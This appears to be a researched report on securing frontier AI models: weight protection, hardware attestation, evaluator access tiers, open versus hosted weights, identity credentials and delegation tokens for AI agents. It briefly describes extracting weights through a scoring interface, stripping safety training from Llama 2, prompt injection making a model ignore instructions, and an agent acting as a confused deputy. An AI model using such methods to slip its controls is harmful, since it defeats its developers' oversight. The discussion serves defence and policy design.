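In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now publishes security goals, including ambitious research projects, and regular risk reports with sensitive details removed. Outside experts review the risk reports under certain conditions. According to AiNews, Anthropic had acknowledged before the rewrite that one company might not be able to defend against state attackers alone.

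An expert who reviews a risk report can judge its reasoning, but doesn't necessarily test whether one engineer could copy the weights. Public scores have a similar limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what the companies do. A careless developer with a well-written policy could therefore outscore one with excellent secret controls.

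The signatories of the September accord agreed to appoint auditors, who could provide better evidence if they test the controls themselves. In a useful test, an auditor would use an ordinary engineer's credentials to try to move a dummy file as large as the weights out of the developer's systems. RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials for this reason.

A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers data centres at the highest security level, appeared in 2026, and IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. Training methods are valuable secrets too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can reveal one in a short conversation, which no limit on outbound data would catch. A rival who learned the method would still need the computing power to use it.

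### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The computer's administrator could then normally copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in a protected area of the processor that the administrator can't read.

Suppose a developer lets a bank run a model in the bank's own data centre. Before the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights, it needs to know that the bank's machine has a secure hardware area in which to run the model. The developer can check this through hardware attestation, a signed measurement of the machine's hardware and software.

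1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service. It also lists the processors and exact software versions that may receive the key.
2. The bank downloads the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
3. When the bank's machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A change to the software changes the hash.
4. The machine asks for the key, and the key service sends it a random value for this request alone.
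5. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the random value and the temporary public key.
6. The key service checks that a genuine processor from an approved manufacturer signed the report, that the random value is right, and that the hashes match its list. It also checks that nobody has turned on a debugging mode that would expose the memory.
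7. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only the protected area has the private key, so an administrator who intercepts the message can't open it.
8. The protected area decrypts the weights and starts the model.

A large model runs on several graphics processors, and each needs to pass a similar check before it receives any part of the weights.

The random value prevents anyone from reusing an old report, as the nonce does in a federated login. The temporary key ties the answer to the protected area that made the report. Without the temporary key, an attacker could forward a genuine report from one machine and collect the decryption key on another.

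The check answers only some of the questions the developer might have about the bank.

| Question | What attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Is the processor genuine? | Yes, if the manufacturer's signing keys are safe |
| Is the approved software running? | Yes, when the processor made the report |
| Is that software free of flaws? | No |
| Who owns the machine, and where is it? | No, unless a separate record links the processor to an owner and a place |
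| Who is sending prompts, and why? | No |

Attestation gives the same result for the bank as for a criminal who buys the right processor and runs the approved software, so the developer still has to verify the bank and record which machines belong to it. However, the approved software can keep the developer's filters on and require each user to log in. Attestation shows that the software does both, but it can't show that the person at the keyboard is the analyst.

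The developer can also regain some ability to revoke access by requiring the machine to request the key again each day. If the bank loses its approval, the software erases the key and stops. This works because the developer knows which software is running. The developer can't rely on an ordinary downloaded copy to stop itself.

The weak points are the physical hardware and the approved list. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks, although RAND requires such protection for SL4. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist.

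Anyone who can edit the approved list could add software that copies the weights, so changes to the list also need approval by two people. In RAND's stricter version for SL4, the protected area creates the weights' key itself, and the key exists nowhere else. This prevents employees from leaking the key from a key service, but the developer needs another safe way to move the model to a new machine.

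### Three access levels for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release. Like Anthropic's contractors, they need access that the public doesn't have, and some useful tests require more than sending prompts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

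| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, including to versions trained without refusals, read the model's reasoning and turn filters off | The system prompt, the subjects in the training data and details of the safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Large gains in ability |
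| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal calculations, and train it with their own scoring formula | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Exceptional gains, or a release that depends on the results |

The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and the third allows more. In practice, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they accept that others may interpret the code differently.

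Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find abilities that prompts alone would miss. A model may refuse or perform badly in a short test but show a dangerous skill after a little extra training. However, an evaluator with a version that doesn't refuse could use it for a real cyberattack, and one who works for several developers could pass secrets between them.

Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts that close automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, separation of duties, and supervised work at the developer's offices. They consider AL2 clearly achievable now. They say nobody outside the developers appears to have tried AL3 on a closed model.

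Even at AL3, evaluators don't have to receive the weights, because they can work through an interface to the developer's servers. This is safer than sending them the weights, but RAND notes that an engineer who can run any scoring formula through an interface and see the result can easily extract the weights. For example, if the formula can refer to the weights, the engineer could set the "score" equal to one weight, then repeat this for the next. A developer that offers AL3 would therefore need to restrict the formulas or limit the total output.

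The levels also describe what evaluators receive, not how the developer confirms who they are or stops them from lending their accounts.

### Should the most capable models stay hosted?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access. Simple models for learning would have open weights, and anyone could use them anonymously. Models for research and business would have stricter controls as they became more capable. Only approved organisations could use the most capable models, and the public could not download their weights.

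Critics of publishing model weights mainly argue that a safety test of a published model is weak evidence about the versions people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing costs. The developer can't correct or withdraw such versions.

Toh and Jain would grade each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its use and safety record. The highest of these grades sets the tier. This stops a developer from lowering a dangerous model's tier by calling it educational, but it can also put harmless models in a high tier. They place any model intended for operational use in financial markets in the top tier, however limited its abilities. Read literally, this rule would stop a bank from downloading a small public model to sort its traders' messages.

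Open weights have practical benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient data without the developer keeping the prompts. Scientists can repeat an analysis with exactly the same model. A company with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept working through the June suspension, though it might still have had legal duties.

Open weights also help competition. A start-up can adapt an open model for a language that large developers neglect, and customers can switch to an open model if a provider raises its prices or rejects their application. Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had published free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta released the next generation that July with permission for most commercial use. Hosted access for approved researchers can replace open weights for some research, but the researchers need the developer's permission,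 even when they want to criticise its model.

Toh and Jain admit that their scheme would concentrate power. Like Shevlane, they would rather leave the decision to public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, than to developers. Those bodies would have to be more open about their criteria than the US government has been about its partner lists.

Much of the disagreement depends on what attackers can already get. Keeping a model hosted inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers if an equally capable model is already open. But publishing a model that can do something dangerous that no open model can gives everyone that ability permanently. Toh and Jain grade models mainly by their own abilities and pay little attention to what open models can already do. They also concede that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so hosting can delay the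 spread of an ability but probably not prevent it.

A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, and even this delay gives defenders a head start. That is a good reason to begin with hosting for the few models that clearly exceed every open one in a dangerous field, but it does little to justify keeping the weights closed once comparable models are freely available, or restricting the much larger number of models that never posed such a risk.

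## Proposed credentials for people and their AI agents

As long as the most capable models stay hosted, their providers need good evidence about users, but the present checks leave gaps. A tester has to show a whole identity document to prove one or two facts. One organisation can open thousands of accounts. When a program sends a request, the provider often can't tell which person is behind it. Researchers have proposed a different credential for each problem.

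### Proving one fact about a tester

Suppose a penetration tester applies for a restricted model, and the provider wants to know whether she holds a current accreditation. Showing a government ID would reveal her date of birth and perhaps her address. A verifiable credential is a set of claims signed by an issuer, in this case the accreditation body. The tester, called the holder, keeps the credential on her phone and presents it to the model provider, called the verifier. Selective disclosure lets her reveal some of the claims and hide the rest.

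1. The accreditation body checks the tester's qualifications and lists its claims about her, such as her name, date of birth, grade and certificate number. It adds a random value to each claim and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It signs the list of hashes, along with a public key whose private half never leaves her phone. It sends her the signed list, the claims and the random values.
3. The model provider asks her phone for the grade alone, and sends a random value for this request.
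4. The phone shows her who is asking and for what. If she agrees, it sends the signed list, her grade and the random value that belongs to it. It also signs the provider's random value with its private key.
5. The provider checks both signatures, recomputes the hash of the grade and finds it in the signed list.

The random values in the first step keep the other claims hidden. Without them, the provider could hash every date in the past hundred years, about 36,500 of them, and see which one matched the hash of her date of birth. The phone's signature stops someone who has copied the credential from using it on another device.

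GA4GH visas are also signed claims that a researcher takes from one service to another, but an archive sees everything in a visa. In an ordinary federated login, the identity provider takes part every time and can see which services the user visits. With the proposed credentials, the accreditation body is not involved when the user presents one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a privacy advantage, but notes that OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking access.

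The accreditation body may later withdraw her accreditation, and a signature can't show that. Issuers can record revocations in a status list, in which each credential has a numbered position and one bit shows whether it is still valid. To revoke a credential, the issuer changes its bit and publishes a newly signed list. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes. The provider downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn whose credential the provider is checking. If the provider fetches the list once a day, a revoked credential can keep working for up to a day. If the provider checks only when the tester applies, it will miss any later revocation.

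Even with selective disclosure, two services that compare records can recognise the tester, because her phone sends the same signature each time. The issuer can give her many copies of the credential, each for a single use. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that this prevents services from linking her visits to each other, but doesn't prevent an issuer and a service from linking them by working together. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent both kinds of linking, because it convinces the verifier that she holds a valid credential without showing the credential. One such scheme takes less than a second on a phone.

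For a restricted tier, though, a provider may not want applicants to have that much privacy. If it knows only that an accredited tester applied, it can't easily ban her for misuse, because she can reapply and appear to be a different tester. It would probably also ask for her name or a lasting identifier.

### The European wallet

The European Union is setting up a system of this kind for all its residents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that every member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and that certain private companies must accept wallets a year later. A wallet is a phone app that holds its user's state identification data and can hold professional certificates. People can choose not to have one.

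Most EU countries will probably launch their digital identity wallets late. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had a beta version, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would miss the deadline. A software vendor's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), counted three wallets in production that month. But in November the European Commission listed no national wallet as certified, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*, and one industry executive thought full certification could take until late 2027.

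Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027. Biometric Update's *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases* reports that the wallet should hold credentials from the construction industry. A tester's accreditation could work similarly. The first version won't support logging in under a pseudonym. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* adds that a study for the national consumer federation found the linking problem described above, in which services compare signed credentials to follow a user.

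American model providers face a further obstacle, because only registered organisations may request data from a wallet, and a company must be registered in a member state to sign up. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably have to go through a European subsidiary. Anthropic would also have to change its identity check, which doesn't even accept digital driving licences. The wallet also wouldn't help testers outside the EU, such as those in Brazil.

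### One credential per person

An accredited user can still open ten accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The issuer could be a government or another trusted body, and would rely on offline evidence, such as a passport or a visit in person, because AI systems can't convincingly pass as people offline.

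Adler and colleagues set two requirements. The issuer must give each person at most one credential and check periodically that the original holder still has it. The holder's activity must also be unlinkable, meaning that nobody can connect what she does at one service with what she does at another, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

To meet both requirements, the holder's phone can combine a secret in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym, and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The credential always gives the same pseudonym at one model provider, and a different, unrelated pseudonym at each other service. If the holder tries to open a second account, the provider sees that the pseudonym already has one. If she breaks the rules, the provider can ban the pseudonym without learning her name.

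The provider would probably accept several issuers, and a person could get a credential from each. If issuer number *i* allows *kᵢ* accounts, the limit is:

> accounts per person ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

If four issuers each gave a person one credential, and each credential allowed one account, the network behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report would have needed at least 6,000 people. Forged passports wouldn't help unless they also fooled an issuer. But the limit applies only to the number of accounts, so one account could still relay requests for a dozen strangers. It also fits business customers badly, because a company may send the work of thousands of employees through a single account.

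A personhood credential doesn't show that its holder is competent or means well. The bank's analyst, a first-year student and a convicted fraudster could each get one. It could still be useful in a restricted tier alongside other evidence. For example, the researcher who publishes under a pseudonym could offer a personhood credential and her public record of discoveries instead of a government ID. The provider would then have evidence of her skill and a way to ban her permanently, but it would lack the deterrent that comes from knowing her legal name.

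### Rental, exclusion and the power of issuers

The obvious way around the limit is to pay people for their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, to appear if services don't limit how often a credential can be used. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier system that tested whether its users were human, rented out their keys to "puppeteers" who controlled many identities at once.

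Limits make rental more expensive but don't prevent it. By 2010 people were solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots for as little as a dollar per thousand. One worker could solve thousands of puzzles, but would have only one credential from each issuer to rent out. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that such systems' guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential. Regular checks on the holder help, because the renter needs the holder again for each check. But unlinkability protects renters too, since nobody can trace a rented credential to its owner through the services where it is used.

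The issuer has to decide how easily people can replace lost or stolen credentials. If replacement is easy, people can report false losses and collect several credentials, but if it is hard, someone who loses a phone may be locked out of every service that requires one.

Some people would be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often struggle to obtain or keep one. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from its critics. Issuers' other powers need checking too, because an issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist and may be able to decide which services can use its credentials.

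Adler and colleagues recommend audits and several competing issuers, so that people can go to another issuer if one rejects them. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it conflicts with the limit on accounts, because every extra issuer adds a term to the sum above. A provider that accepted 20 issuers would protect users' choice well but hardly restrict a network of false accounts.

Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept and framework that has not been deployed. The company World scans people's irises for a similar purpose and says it has verified about 18 million people. However, Adler and colleagues did not assess whether existing systems such as World's meet their two requirements.

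Porcelli's own proposal would build on the European wallet. A registered issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a limited number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, so it couldn't recognise them later. Websites would accept the tokens and, on Porcelli's reading of the rules, wouldn't have to register, which could remove the obstacle for American providers. However, present wallets let a user delete one pseudonym and create another, so the issuer can't yet use pseudonyms to limit each person's tokens. The tokens also carry no pseudonym, so a provider couldn't recognise a banned user who returned with a new token.

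### Authority for an agent

A growing share of requests comes from AI agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out. Adler and colleagues suggest linking an agent to a personhood credential to show that it acts for a real person. But the provider of a restricted tier also needs to know who that person is and what they allowed the agent to do.

South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which extends OpenID Connect with two new tokens. For an approved tester at the bank, it would work like this.

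1. The tester logs in to the bank's identity provider, which issues the usual ID token about her.
2. She registers her agent there. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens by their hashes, and states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
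4. The agent presents the tokens to the model provider. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together, and then applies its own rules to the tester and the request.

An agent's scope is the hardest part to get right. South and colleagues separate the resources an agent may use from the tasks it may perform. An ordinary program can enforce a resource limit such as "this model, in this project, until six o'clock", but two readers could interpret a task description such as "test only what you need to" differently. South and colleagues recommend enforcing resource limits with formal rules and treating plain-language instructions as guidance, because a malicious web page or document can trick a model into ignoring instructions.

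A model could translate the tester's instructions into formal rules for her to approve. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone tried something similar, using models from Anthropic and Mistral to turn contracts into network access rules. People had to approve high-risk changes, and the companies fed in conflicting data to find weaknesses. But a tester who sees 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

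A delegation token could also list the systems the agent may attack. This wouldn't close the gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules about permission from the target's owner, because the tester signs the token herself. The owner would have to sign the list of systems.

The scheme also has drawbacks for users. They may have to log in separately for each service the agent uses, and the identity provider can see which services those are.

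### A task started by someone else

Suppose the tester's agent also answers messages in a team chat channel. A developer at the bank who isn't approved for the restricted model asks the agent to write an exploit for a flaw in a supplier's software. The agent sends the request to the model. What the provider can record depends on the credential the agent presents.

| Credential | Identities the provider can record | Result |
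|---|---|---|
| API key | The bank's organisation and project | The model answers |
| Token from workload identity federation | The bank and the agent's program | The model answers |
| Delegation token from the tester, covering any exploit work | The tester, the agent and the scope | The model answers, and the log names the tester |
| Delegation token from the developer | The developer, the agent and the scope | The provider refuses, because the developer isn't approved |

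With an ordinary API key, the provider sees only that a request came from an approved customer. The tester's delegation token adds her name, her agent and the limits she set. That would help an investigator a lot if she had started the task, but someone else did, so the log would point to the wrong person. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

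The fourth row gives the right result, but the agent has to get a new delegation from whoever starts each task. The bank's chat software must therefore confirm who wrote the message, and the agent must not fall back on the tester's token. The model provider can't see whether either condition holds. The tester could also read the developer's request, decide that it is legitimate and sign a delegation for that one task, which would make her properly accountable for it.

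*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, found that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions. It also warns that when agents create other agents, the original limits can become less clear with each new agent.

Revocation also becomes harder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can cancel one link in such a chain. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent authorisation remains. If two testers delegated work to the same agent and one left the bank, the agent could continue under the other's authority. This is convenient for the team, but someone should check that the agent has dropped the first tester's tasks.

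### Standards and trials in 2026

Part of authenticated delegation already exists as a standard. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, by the login company Oleria, describes a six-year-old extension to OAuth in which a token can name both a user and the agent acting for them. The user's token can also list the agents that may act for them, and the login server refuses any others.

In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the industry basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to revoke its keys. It received more than 600 responses. In August, NIST warned that early agent systems were repeating old mistakes, including shared credentials and long-lived API keys.

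Harold Booth and colleagues published ten design principles in a NIST post on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle. Its demonstration project was still being planned in November, according to the programme for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

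Companies have moved faster, mostly in other areas. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa that let agents shop or pay for people. In Google's version, the user signs a permission tied to the details of one transaction. This would also help in the chat example, because a permission tied to one exploit task couldn't cover the developer's request. In September, Nvidia released a platform that controls agents' identity and authority while they run (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

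One small trial did include access to a model. In October, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026) described a complete run with two users, two agents, a tool, a model and an outside service. The institute ran the trial on a computing cluster using its own design. The trial is therefore evidence that the parts can work together, but not that a commercial provider would accept another organisation's delegation tokens for a restricted tier.

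None of the three proposals appears to be in use yet for access to restricted models. The European wallet is the furthest along, but its purpose is general identification. In the published rules of their cyber programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic don't ask for a wallet credential, a personhood credential or a delegation token. The closest system in use is Anthropic's workload identity federation, which gives the bank's agent its own identity but doesn't show Anthropic who asked the agent to do the work.
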